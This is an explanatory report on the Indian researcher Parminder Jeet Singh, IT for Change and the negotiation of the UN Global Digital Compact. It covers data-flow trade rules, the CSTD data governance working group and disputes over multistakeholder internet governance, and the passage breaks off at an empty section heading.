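# Parminder Jeet Singh, IT for Change and the UN Global Digital Compact

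## Who Singh and IT for Change are, and how the compact was negotiated

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations member states on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence. According to the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, world leaders adopted it at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, as part of a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future.

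Parminder Jeet Singh is an Indian researcher on digital policy and a former executive director of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru. IT for Change holds that a few very large platform, cloud and AI companies, which it calls Big Tech, set the terms of the digital economy for everyone else. It treated the compact as a chance for governments to change that. Singh had left the organisation before the UN published a first draft, so the demands IT for Change made in response to the drafts in 2024 appear under other people's names, and his views cannot be inferred from them.

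### Singh's career and writing

Singh has worked on internet policy both inside and outside official bodies. The World Economic Forum's profile *Parminder Jeet Singh* lists his main posts. He advised the UN's Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy but take no binding decisions. He also sat on UN committees that dealt with new structures for global internet policy and improvements to the forum. In India, he served on the government's expert committee on a data governance framework. More recently, he joined a task force on digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, that public and private services run on. The task force was part of Think20, a network of research institutes that advises the G20 group of large economies.

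His UN work concerned questions left unresolved by the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis meeting created the Internet Governance Forum for discussion and promised "enhanced cooperation", under which governments would work out public policy for the internet together. Little came of the promise. In Global Policy Forum's early briefing *Global Digital Compact*, Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change write that two UN working groups on enhanced cooperation ended without a result, for which they blame the United States and its technology companies' lobbies. They cite a 2015 text by Singh in the same passage. For IT for Change, the compact reopened a question that governments had failed to settle for almost twenty years.

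Singh left IT for Change in 2022 or 2023, at least some months before the compact's first draft of April 2024. The exact date is not known. He and Gurumurthy were joint executive directors in 2020–21, according to IT for Change's *Our Team*. He still represented the organisation in 2022, during Indonesia's G20 presidency, when he presented a paper on data flows to a meeting of civil society and government working groups, according to IT for Change's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). By late 2023 he was signing as an independent researcher.

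IT for Change's catalogue of Singh's writing, *Parminder Jeet Singh*, runs to 2023 and contains no text on the compact. Its main entries concern the economics of data and the power of large companies. In the 2020 working paper *Breaking Up Big Tech*, Singh argued that competition law alone could not deal with digital concentration and proposed separating the companies' data, cloud and intelligence businesses. The entries from 2023 are about AI, including one on what society should do after ChatGPT. These texts are good evidence of how he thinks about digital rules, but no evidence of what he thought of any particular draft of the compact.

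### IT for Change and its coalition

IT for Change describes its mission as "democratizing the control and use of digital technologies". It had more than fifty staff in 2021–22, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2022), and does more than lobby at the UN. Its field centre in rural Mysuru runs seven information centres with local women's collectives, where villagers learn about and apply for welfare schemes. The organisation has also built connections with developing-country governments. It takes credit for the idea of "digital industrialization", which the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, used in a ministerial declaration. That is its own estimate of its influence, but it suggests that the organisation had an audience among the states that would later negotiate the compact.

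Gurumurthy, a founding member of IT for Change, is now its executive director and sits on a UN working group on data governance, according to the organisation's *ITfC Leadership Team*. Chami was deputy director in 2020–21. The two have written much of the organisation's commentary on the compact together.

IT for Change worked on the compact largely through a coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum. The forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* lists fifteen members, including Oxfam International, the union federation Public Services International, the feminist network DAWN and Third World Network. Six more groups, several of them Latin American media organisations, endorsed the text. The submission is thus a position that unions, development charities and digital rights groups could all accept, and some of it may not reflect IT for Change's own views.

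Even so, the line between the two is blurred because IT for Change often spoke for the coalition. Merrin Muhammed Ashraf addressed the compact's organisers on behalf of both on 13 February 2024 (IT for Change, 2024). On 8 March, IT for Change submitted written comments for the coalition (IT for Change, 2024). Gurumurthy and her colleague Amay Korjan represented both in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), a session on what the compact should offer the global South.

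### What kind of agreement it is, and who could negotiate

The terms *multilateral* and *multistakeholder* recur throughout the dispute. A multilateral decision is made by governments, each with an equal say. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss or decide together. This can mean anything from a hearing at which companies may speak to a body in which they have the same standing as states. The Global Digital Justice Forum objected to the latter, which it called the "equal footing" model, but still wanted a strong role for civil society.

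Only governments negotiated the compact's text, although it was first proposed in multistakeholder terms. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it in 2021, he suggested a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" involving the UN, governments, the private sector and civil society. Two years later his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Internet Governance Forum session that governments would negotiate the text and others would contribute. He conceded that the process had "an intergovernmental bias in a sense". Companies and civil society groups could make commitments under the finished compact, but they had no vote on its wording.

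Outsiders could still comment. In *Global Digital Compact*, Amrita (2023) forwarded to a mailing list the UN's instructions for a consultation that April: register on a website, ask for a place on the speakers' list during the meeting, and send written input through the same site. Taking part was easy, but it is unclear how much effect it had. *The UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024), a seminar transcript from the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information, includes comments by Chris Buckridge, a consultant and board member of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He said the consultations had left no strong record of the input or of how it would be used, but he thought the first draft showed signs of listening.

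IT for Change feared too much corporate influence, but some critics were concerned about too much government involvement. *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), from advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, warned of a shift away from the multistakeholder model towards multilateralism. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) held that digital governance needs both approaches.

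Countries also need people to exercise the equal say they have on paper. Anriette Esterhuysen of APC told the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information seminar that developing countries' delegations already followed the WSIS process in Geneva, and that a second digital process in New York would divide their time. She was arguing for running the compact's follow-up from Geneva, but the difficulty applies equally to the negotiation itself.

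The compact is not legally binding, which limited what anyone could win. Ashraf's statement asked for a treaty process on digital human rights and binding international frameworks for data and AI, but the compact could at most have promised to start work on such instruments. It still had some standing because governments agreed on the text. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) calls it "the first truly multilateral instrument" to cover digital governance comprehensively, while noting that consensus was hard to reach.

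### From the 2021 proposal to a first draft

Guterres proposed the compact in his report *Our Common Agenda*, after member states had pledged in 2020 to improve digital cooperation. Two ambassadors then ran the process as co-facilitators, who at the UN chair the talks and are responsible for each draft. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, dates the appointment of the first pair, from Rwanda and Sweden, to October 2022. Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later. That month, the Internet Governance Forum (2023) addressed a letter to Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, who oversaw the drafting to completion.

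The UN collected written submissions until 30 April 2023. Between March and June the co-facilitators also held eight "deep-dives", or consultations on single themes such as data protection, human rights and AI. IT for Change spoke at a consultation on 3 February (IT for Change, *Consultation on Global Digital Compact*, 2023), and Viraj Desai spoke for it about digital commons on 14 June (IT for Change, *Consultation on the Global Digital Compact*, 2023).

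In May 2023, with two of the eight deep-dives still to come, Guterres issued a policy brief with his own proposals. They included an advisory service on digital human rights, a high-level body on AI and a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the compact. The Freedom Online Coalition's advisers objected that the UN had not analysed the written submissions either, so the brief appeared to fix the agenda in advance. The dates support their objection about timing, but the brief did not bind the governments that would negotiate the compact.

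The proposed Digital Cooperation Forum drew the most opposition. William Drake, who chaired the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information seminar, recalled that it seemed to duplicate the Internet Governance Forum under closer control from New York, and that the idea was eventually dropped. *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise*, published in IT for Change's online magazine Bot Populi within about a week of the brief, praised the brief's diagnosis but expressed doubts about the detail.

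Eneström and Milambo published a list of possible elements for the compact in February 2024 and took written comments until 8 March, when IT for Change submitted the coalition's. The Zero Draft, the first full negotiating text, followed on 1 April. It had five objectives and ten principles, and proposed an international scientific panel on AI, a yearly global dialogue on AI governance and a new UN office to coordinate digital work. Buckridge found the draft longer than some had expected and assumed governments would cut it.

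### From the Zero Draft to adoption

The work then followed the usual UN pattern. Governments went through the text in formal sessions called readings, after which the co-facilitators issued numbered revisions (Rev 1, Rev 2 and so on). The first reading took place on 5 April. Drake noted that eleven days later the UN had still not held a consultation where business, technical experts and civil society could respond to the draft.

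Rev 1 came out in May. Its opening, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), acknowledged the difficulties of countries with "pressing development needs and limited resources". In *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Global Digital Justice Forum welcomed new language on concentrated market power and the right to development, and judged Rev 1 more ambitious than the Zero Draft, but complained that the commitments on human rights had shrunk.

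Rev 2 followed on 26 June. In July the co-facilitators put Rev 3 under a silence procedure, a UN method by which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. On 16 July Chris Disspain (2024), in the email thread *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, listed the G77, India, Russia, the United States, Britain, the European side, and a group made up of Canada, Australia and New Zealand as objectors. India belongs to the G77 but evidently had its own objections too. Disspain gave no reasons, but it is unlikely that the United States and the G77 wanted all the same changes. Civil society had no formal part in this stage, since only a state can object.

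The co-facilitators produced Rev 4 in late August. Gurumurthy and Chami attacked the text that month in Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), asking in the headline whether it was sliding back to "a failed free-market playbook". In September, Russia tried to postpone adoption of the Pact for the Future and its annexes, including the compact, but all were adopted on 22 September. In October, Gurumurthy and Chami wrote about what civil society should do next, in an article that appears in IT for Change's *Publications Annexure* (2025).

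The table sets the main stages beside responses from IT for Change and the coalition. None of these responses is credited to Singh.

| Date | Stage of the compact | Response | Published or delivered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 April 2023 | Call for written inputs | Submission on eight themes | Global Digital Justice Forum |
| May 2023 | Secretary-General's policy brief | Commentary about a week later | Bot Populi |
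| June 2023 | Deep-dive on digital commons | Statement, 14 June | Viraj Desai, for IT for Change |
| February–March 2024 | Preparation of the Zero Draft | Statement, 13 February | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf, for IT for Change and the coalition |
| February–March 2024 | Preparation of the Zero Draft | Written input, 8 March | IT for Change, for the coalition |
| May 2024 | Rev 1 | Input to a virtual consultation | Global Digital Justice Forum |
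| Late August 2024 | Rev 4 | Article, August | Gurumurthy and Chami, in Bot Populi |
| 22 September 2024 | Adoption | Article, October | Gurumurthy and Chami, as listed by IT for Change |

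## Who controls data across borders

While the UN was preparing the compact, Singh wrote about a dispute over data at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some WTO members had been negotiating rules for electronic commerce since 2019, in talks called the Joint Statement Initiative, but India stayed out. The United States wanted rules that would let data cross borders freely, stop governments from requiring companies to store data locally, and protect source code from forced disclosure, but it withdrew its support for all of these in October 2023. Leblond, in *After USTR’s move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*, dates the announcement to 25 October. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* gives 29 October, but that was a Sunday, so the earlier date is more likely.

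The US Trade Representative said the aim was to leave "enough policy space" for debates on these matters. Policy space is a state's freedom to choose its own regulation and industrial policy, unrestricted by international commitments. Developing countries had long used the same argument against the American proposals. South Centre (2023), a think tank that developing-country governments set up, said the decision validated the African Group at the WTO, which had spent seven years defending its right to regulate electronic commerce.

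### Singh's argument

Singh responded in *The Hindu* on 11 November 2023 with an article titled *The U.S.’s signal of a huge digital shift*. He began with the journalist Thomas Friedman's 2005 claim that the world had become flat, with digital technology giving people everywhere the same opportunities. Singh treated this as an American worldview that Washington had promoted first in the name of development and then democracy.

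Singh objected that the trade proposals, taken together, would prevent states from regulating Big Tech or building digital industries of their own. Companies could move data freely, keep their source code closed and put their servers wherever they liked, so regulators could not inspect their systems and local companies could not get the data they needed to build services. After the United States dropped the proposals, he argued that the countries that had refused them were right and that developing countries had a good opportunity to write effective rules.

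The American explanation supports the case for regulating technology companies better than the case for building a national industry. The US government wanted room for its own debates about regulation. It did not say that India or Kenya should be free to favour domestic companies over American ones, which they may need to do to build a national industry.

Singh also worried that the American retreat could leave the digital world without common rules and split it into a US bloc and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology. He proposed resisting this with open standards and domestic industrial policy. Open standards let a country combine products from different suppliers, so buying one American or Chinese system does not commit it to the rest. Industrial policy gives it some suppliers of its own. But the two can conflict if a government protects its domestic companies by setting standards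 that nobody else uses.

Events since then have only partly fit his forecast. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, describes a China-led AI cooperation body with 29 members, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Pax Silica, an American-led group on the AI supply chain. He also lists arrangements run by the OECD, the G7 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These are separate groups that each choose their own members, so countries with little to offer may end up outside all of them.

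The US retreat was less complete than it looked in 2023. Bot Populi welcomed it but expected Washington to keep supporting other rules that favoured Big Tech, including the WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. By 2025 the United States was again seeking promises about data, this time in bilateral deals. Gurumurthy (2025), in *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, cites a trade agreement with Indonesia that reportedly commits both sides to "provide certainty" about data transfers. She also cites a warning from UN economists that countries may sign such deals for fear of losing ground to neighbours that already have.

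At the WTO, the proposals on data flows are "parked", as Gurumurthy puts it, while the rest of the e-commerce agreement has gone ahead. According to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026), more than 60 members have adopted interim arrangements and hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. The wider moratorium on such duties, which dated from 1998, was not renewed. The agreement therefore leaves countries free to regulate data flows, as Singh's side wants, but a country can still give up that freedom in a bilateral treaty.

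### What a free-flow commitment rules out

Suppose a foreign company runs a farming app in a developing country. Farmers record what they plant and harvest, and the company combines their records to sell crop forecasts and recommend lenders. The government is considering five requirements. The table matches each with the kind of trade rule that could block it, based on the clauses Gurumurthy describes.

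| What the government wants to require | Purpose | Trade rule in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Store farm records on servers in the country | Give courts and regulators access, and local data centres business | Ban on data localisation |
| Keep soil surveys from leaving the country | Protect a resource the government considers strategic | Guarantee of free data flows |
| Open the lender recommendations to public scrutiny | Detect hidden commissions or bias | Protection of source code and algorithms |
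| Give domestic farming apps better placement in app stores | Build a local industry | Ban on less favourable treatment of foreign digital products |
| Make the foreign company share pooled harvest data with local start-ups | Let others build competing forecasts | Same ban, if the duty applies only to foreign companies |

Data sharing is the least clear case. Gurumurthy counts it among the obligations that a country could no longer impose if free data flows were guaranteed. But a company could hand over a copy of its data and still send the original abroad, so the guarantee would not obviously prevent a country from requiring companies to share data.

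Treaties of this kind also contain exceptions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada allows a state to restrict data transfers for a legitimate public policy objective if the restriction goes no further than necessary. It also lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation. A privacy law has a fair chance of qualifying for such an exception, but a rule meant to help local start-ups has much less chance because its purpose is to treat foreign companies differently. The commitments therefore restrict industrial policy more than they restrict regulation, and Singh's case is strongest when he defends a country's right to build an industry.

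### Self-reliant AI

Seven months before the column, Singh made a related argument about AI with Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the Indian software think tank iSPIRT. Their article, *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why*, appeared in the *Hindustan Times* on 25 April 2023. *Atmanirbhar* means self-reliant. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, credits only Singh, but the article's web address names both men.

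Their example is the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, which had shortlisted seven foreign companies to provide AI to help it supervise thousands of financial institutions. Singh and Sharma feared that one company would both build and run the system, with a constant supply of sensitive financial data. Contracts usually stop a supplier from taking personal data away, they wrote, but anonymised data still shows patterns that could give foreign companies an unfair advantage or help a hostile state. They also expected bias from models developed in the United States and partly trained on foreign data. Once the bank depended on the system, they thought, it would be nearly impossible to stop using it, even if the bank discovered faults.

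They asked the bank to keep enough expertise in-house to stay in control and to split the work among different contractors. They pointed to the European Central Bank, which had drawn up a standing list of European and foreign consultants and could choose among them according to how sensitive a task was.

This is sensible advice about buying technology, but it does not show what trade rules do. Digital trade agreements commonly exclude government procurement, so India could follow this advice even after promising free data flows. Singh and Sharma also mention, as proof of Indian skill, that foreign central banks hire Indian companies for the same kind of work. India could lose that work if other countries became equally self-reliant.

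### The case for free data flows

The main alternative to Singh's position is Data Free Flow with Trust, the G7-backed principle that data should cross borders freely, subject to safeguards such as privacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade body for technology companies, supports it. Several governments take a similar view. Canada has called for strong protection of personal data but warned against localisation rules that unduly restrict data flows, according to Gurumurthy (2026) in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work*. Finland wants individuals to control their own data, and sees this as the way to make free flows and fair competition possible.

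The economic argument is that requiring a company to keep separate servers in every country duplicates its costs and may keep small companies out of some markets. In the farming example, the app might become more expensive or disappear. Project DISCO, a blog run by CCIA, warned that the American retreat of 2023 would encourage digital sovereignty policies elsewhere and make the trading system more fragmented and unstable. GZERO Media reported that many business groups, including some outside technology, condemned the retreat.

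CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, applies the argument to India, which it says consistently undermines its own technology interests at the WTO. India sells software and digital services abroad, so it gains when other countries keep their markets open. CFR also noticed that India and the United States had moved closer together, which Singh took as vindication, but CFR thought both countries were being protectionist.

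Gurumurthy replies that free data flows do not benefit both sides equally. Raw data leaves developing countries, companies in the North turn it into forecasts and AI services, and those countries then buy the services at a much higher price. She compares this to colonial trade in commodities. She is concerned with the terms on which data crosses borders and does not argue that it should stay at home.

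Keeping data at home does not by itself produce an industry. South Centre's *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026) defends localisation as a policy tool, but it also reports that two countries have 90 per cent of the world's computing capacity built for AI, and that many developing countries lack the staff and money to enforce their existing data laws. A government that keeps its farm data but lacks computing power can use the data to bargain, but cannot produce forecasts to sell. India may be large enough to bargain effectively. A small country probably is not, which is a reason to pool data regionally. Gurumurthy points to the African Union's data policy framework, which encourages data to move within the continent while respecting each country's sovereignty.

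Another objection is that data stored in a country is easier for its police and security services to reach, and that a government can use the language of sovereignty to cover surveillance. The submissions that Gurumurthy's survey cites in support of collective rights over data include one from Iran, whose government monitors and restricts its citizens' use of the internet.

She would add collective rights to individual ones. She argues that consent and privacy law protect people individually, but much of the value of data comes from combining thousands of people's records, and no individual can bargain over that. She therefore proposes a right of "communities and nations" to decide how their data is used, alongside protection against harm and a community's right to opt out of a dataset. Her argument explains well what privacy law misses. It is weaker on surveillance, because communities and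 nations often disagree, and a minority that distrusts its government gains little when that government exercises the right on its behalf.

### The data clauses in the compact

IT for Change and its coalition addressed data in their 2023 submission and again in their responses to the drafts. They wanted a defence against trade law and also the binding framework on data that Ashraf had requested. In September 2024, IT for Change also insisted on each state's autonomy over data flows.

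These demands are in tension, since binding rules would limit the autonomy of the states that accept them. Gurumurthy's later submission suggests how they might be reconciled. All states would write the international rules jointly and as equals, and the rules would leave each state room to regulate data flows in its own strategic interest. She wants this done outside trade agreements, which in her view put profit before human rights. But the countries with the largest technology companies would also have to agree.

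The adopted compact left the matter unsettled. Its clause on cross-border data flows, worded much like the G7's language, commits governments to seek ways for data to move with trust while respecting privacy safeguards and applicable law. In paragraph 48, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces, governments promise to support "interoperability between national, regional and international data policy frameworks", meaning that different countries' rules should work together without being identical. They also ask the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group, which may recommend "equitable and interoperable" arrangements.

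The group's four subjects are the principles of data governance, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and "safe, secure, and trusted" data flows. Including benefit-sharing allowed developing countries to discuss who profits from data, and the reference to trusted flows kept the G7's idea under discussion. Because the compact is not binding, it neither takes away a state's right to keep data at home nor protects a state that has given up that right in a trade agreement.

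### The UN working group

The commission settled the group's membership in March 2025. IISD reported that it has 27 states and 27 non-state members. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chairs the group. This equal split is close to the "equal footing" that Gurumurthy's coalition had opposed, although the group can only make recommendations.

In August 2025 Gurumurthy, a member of the working group, made a submission on each of the four subjects. IT for Change's *Submissions to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance* summarises them. In the one on data flows, she argued against free-flow clauses. On principles, IT for Change (2025) accepted that common data formats reduce duplication but doubted that they lead to fair innovation without strong rules. On benefits, Gurumurthy (2025) argued for governing data as an economic resource. IT for Change had explained the reasoning in *Data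 governance for equitable development* (2024), a month after the compact was adopted. Data becomes more valuable when people can combine it, so policymakers concentrate on opening it up. Gurumurthy worries that the companies best equipped to use open data will take most of the gain.

Her January 2026 paper turned this into proposals. She called for "bounded openness", meaning that data would be shared with conditions on its use. In a shared pool of health or farm data, for example, users would have to keep the data traceable and return some of its value to the public. She also wanted to narrow trade secret protection so that companies could not claim exclusive access to the data they hold about a society. A shorter version, *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development* (Gurumurthy, 2026), asked the group to make collective rights in data a fundamental principle.

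Other members and observers disagreed. The International Chamber of Commerce treated interoperability as aligning national data protection laws so that data could circulate freely. Isabel de Sola Criado of the UN's digital office was more optimistic about the group's prospects, telling UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, "We are coming towards a convergent position." She meant that governments, businesses and civil society were increasingly willing to share data if they could agree on principles and safeguards. The submissions suggest that they disagree about the safeguards, which for Canada and Finland mean privacy and individual control and for Gurumurthy mean limits on who may profit.

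The work has taken longer than planned. The draft terms of reference from UN CSTD (2025) allowed at most five meetings, ending by April 2026, and promised detailed proposals for sharing benefits. UN CSTD (2026) records that the commission heard only an update from Patriota that April. A first draft of the progress report was on the agenda in June, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes one sentence from the draft that neither side would object to, which says that AI systems depend on the quality and provenance of data and calls for coordinated governance of both.

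UNCTAD scheduled the group's seventh meeting for September 2026 and its eighth for 4–5 November to continue preparing the report. By early December, the group appeared not to have published a final version. The compact asks for a report by the General Assembly's eighty-first session, which runs until September 2027, so the group had not missed its deadline. The commission will consider the report in April 2027.

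Governments are also due to review the compact in 2027. Schoemaker argues that much depends on how widely they define the review. A narrow review would check progress on the compact's paragraphs, while a wide one could also examine arrangements made elsewhere, such as the World Data Organization that China launched in Beijing in March 2026.

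## Multistakeholder language and the influence of companies

The UN working group on data gives non-state members half its seats. IT for Change worries that arrangements of this kind may let companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The same concern lay behind a dispute over how the compact should describe internet governance, particularly whether to call it "multilateral".

### The objection to equal footing

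Suppose an international body is deciding whether social media companies must let outside researchers inspect their recommendation systems. If governments decide, the companies can lobby for a weaker rule, but they have no vote. If the body works by consensus and companies take part on the same terms as governments, a company can block the rule by refusing to agree. The rule may not even be proposed, because members seldom propose rules they expect to fail.

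Bot Populi traces the multistakeholder model to the early internet, which governments, companies, engineers and academics built and managed together. It objects to using the model for public policy. Stakeholders take part because they have an interest in the outcome, while citizens take part as members of the community that has to live under the rules. A platform company has a large interest in regulation and can pay staff to defend that interest, but most of its users have no one to represent them in the discussions.

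This argument applies best to bodies that make decisions. The Internet Governance Forum makes none, so no company can veto anything there. Companies may still influence what governments discuss and which solutions seem realistic. Renata Avila of the Open Knowledge Foundation told the 2023 Forum session that people keep asking for Big Tech to have a place at the table, when in many countries "they own the table".

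Singh's record here comes mainly from his UN committee work on enhanced cooperation. The Tunis Agenda, the main text from the 2005 summit, says that enhanced cooperation should enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their public policy roles, but not to manage day-to-day technical matters. This promised equality between governments at a time when the United States alone supervised the internet's naming system. Supporters of multistakeholder governance later used the same phrase for equality between governments and companies. IT for Change rejects that use but wants governments to be equal with one another.

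In 2021, civil society groups campaigned against a proposed high-level multistakeholder body on digital cooperation. The campaign is evidence of those groups' views, but Singh's personal part in it is unclear.

### The Digital Cooperation Forum

IT for Change thought that Guterres was proposing a similar body, the Digital Cooperation Forum, in his policy brief of May 2023. States, companies and civil society would meet there to follow up on the compact. Guterres cited the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and workers negotiate together, as proof that three-sided bodies can work.

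Gurumurthy, Chami and three colleagues replied in Bot Populi that the ILO has rules about who may speak for workers and employers, and a charter of workers' rights that sets legal minimums. The proposed forum had neither. Guterres also suggested including small companies and start-ups through their representative bodies, but the five doubted that this would offset large corporations' power to set the agenda.

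The ILO example supports their case for deciding who represents whom, but not their case for denying companies a vote. Employers' delegates there vote on binding conventions, so business can hold formal power in a body with clear rules.

Chami repeated these objections at the 2023 session and added one about a longer-term proposal for a global commission on sustainable digitalisation. She said the commission would strengthen Big Tech's hold on policy unless it separated the powers of states from those of companies. She also asked whether the Digital Cooperation Forum was meant to be the enhanced cooperation mechanism that governments had never set up.

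The co-facilitators left the forum out of the Zero Draft. ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) presents this as a sign that they had listened to the technical community. But ICANN described the forum as multilateral, while IT for Change had criticised it for treating companies as formal equals of states. Because the two organisations disliked the proposal for opposite reasons, its omission does not show which of them had more influence.

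IT for Change does not reject every multistakeholder process. In April 2024, the NETmundial+10 (2024) conference in Brazil reaffirmed a 2014 declaration that the internet is a global resource to be managed in the public interest. It also gave guidelines for applying the declaration's ten principles for running governance processes. In her May 2024 input, Gurumurthy accepted the principles but wanted to adapt them. This fits Chami's complaint that nobody had worked out how to make multistakeholder governance democratic.

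### The internet governance paragraph

The co-facilitators rewrote the compact's description of internet governance in every draft.

| Text | Who governs the internet | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, 1 April 2024 | "multistakeholder cooperation" maintains it | Starting point |
| Rev 1, 15 May | "all states and other stakeholders" take part | Names states first |
| Rev 2, 26 June | "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches" | Adds "multilateral" and the NETmundial principles |
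| Rev 3, 12 July | Governments, companies, civil society and others, in their "respective roles and responsibilities" | Drops both additions |
| Rev 4, 28 August | Governance should "continue to be global" | Brings in "enhanced cooperation" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Governance is "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" | Keeps "enhanced cooperation" |

Under paragraph 27 of Rev 2, governments would have reaffirmed both multilateral and multistakeholder approaches. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports open internet standards, wanted to remove the reference to multilateral approaches. Its *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) argued that the sentence conflicted with the compact's multistakeholder principle and with the outcome of the ten-year WSIS review. It proposed the Tunis definition instead, in which governments, the private sector and civil society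 develop shared rules "in their respective roles".

IT for Change also appealed to the Tunis Agenda in its submission on the Pact for the Future, citing the principle that internet governance should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". Both quotations are genuine. Under the Agenda, authority over internet policy is also the sovereign right of states, while companies have an important technical and economic role. "Respective roles" can therefore mean either a partnership of equals or a division of labour in which governments make the policy.

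The word "multilateral" mattered because governments could have cited it later to justify an intergovernmental body for internet policy. IT for Change wanted them to have that option, and the technical organisations opposed it. Adding the word would not have given governments any new powers, and ICANN would have gone on coordinating names and addresses as before.

When Rev 3 appeared without the word, the Internet Society asked the negotiators to keep the new paragraph. Rev 4 then made a concession to the other side by including the term "enhanced cooperation". The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's naming system, explained in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) that internet governance specialists had long avoided the term because they thought it could justify new multilateral bodies. Fiona Alexander, a former US official on internet policy, was calmer and described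 Rev 4 on a mailing list as the "2005 status quo on Internet governance".

Her description also fits the adopted compact. CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates* calls it a compromise between states that favoured multistakeholder governance and states that wanted more government oversight of critical internet resources. Some supporters of the multistakeholder model thought their position had weakened. eTrade for all's *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact* expresses disappointment that the final text includes "enhanced cooperation", a term with no agreed definition.

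### The open letter and the rejoinder

Five days after Rev 2, a group of engineers and internet specialists wrote to Guterres and his technology envoy. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations*, Appelquist, Baron, Beeman and colleagues (2024) warned that some proposals for the compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". The signatories, 39 by Bot Populi's count, included Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

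The signatories argued that a hierarchy over technical matters would damage the structure of the internet, which has no central point of control because it consists of many separate networks that join for their own reasons. They said that standards bodies that are open to anyone and decide by consensus had kept it working for decades. They accepted that governments must deal with abuse online, but complained that engineers and other outsiders had only weak ways to take part in the negotiations. They did not identify the clauses that worried them.

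The Global Digital Justice Forum replied in August. IT for Change acts as the coalition's secretariat (IT for Change, *Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder to the Open Letter*). Bot Populi (2024) summarises the reply and adds comments from five members.

The coalition agreed that engineers should take part. It disputed the letter's claim that internet governance had been a success, because Big Tech now dominated a network that had once been open. Richard Hill of the Association for Proper Internet Governance added that governments had made little or no progress on most of the priorities a UN working group had set out in 2005. He thought spam, disinformation and cybersecurity had become worse.

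These claims are compatible. The engineers defended the process that produces technical standards, while the coalition attacked the market built on those standards. Email and web pages still run on open standards, even though a few companies dominate search, social media and cloud computing. It is harder to say whether multistakeholder governance caused that dominance. Governments could have blocked mergers or enforced competition law without changing how engineers set standards, but they mostly did not. The coalition's case is more convincing if it means that years of deference to companies made governments reluctant to act.

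The coalition thought the engineers were alarmist about the danger of central control. It argued that a multilateral agreement was necessary because people have a right to take part equally in the digital economy and governments have a duty to guarantee that right. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, a network that monitors governments' social commitments, pointed out that the United States bans chocolate eggs with toys inside as a danger to children, while social media and AI companies launch harmful products worldwide with hardly any regulation.

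The adopted text supports the coalition on this point, since it creates no UN body to run the internet or set its technical standards. The engineers were right about participation. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) records that the UN did not officially publish Rev 3 and that outsiders saw it only through a leak. According to DNSRF, the 22 August consultation was the public's first chance to comment since May, and each speaker had two minutes.

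The remaining disagreement is about values and depends little on the wording of a particular draft. The engineers trust a process because it is open and the people in it know the technology, while the coalition thinks that rules affecting everyone need the authority of governments answerable to their citizens.

Bot Populi also claims that Cerf backtracked. On 19 August, he and Carol Roach, who chaired the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group, wrote to the co-facilitators in support of Rev 3, the July text. But its internet governance paragraph no longer contained the word "multilateral", so he could consistently oppose the June text and support the July one. In their letter, he and Roach mentioned the "significant evolution of the text" (Internet Governance Forum, 2024). Cerf also did not oppose all state involvement. heise online's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization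 of network governance* reports that he considered stronger state supervision almost inevitable and mainly wanted to prevent accidental damage to global connectivity.

### Evidence of corporate influence

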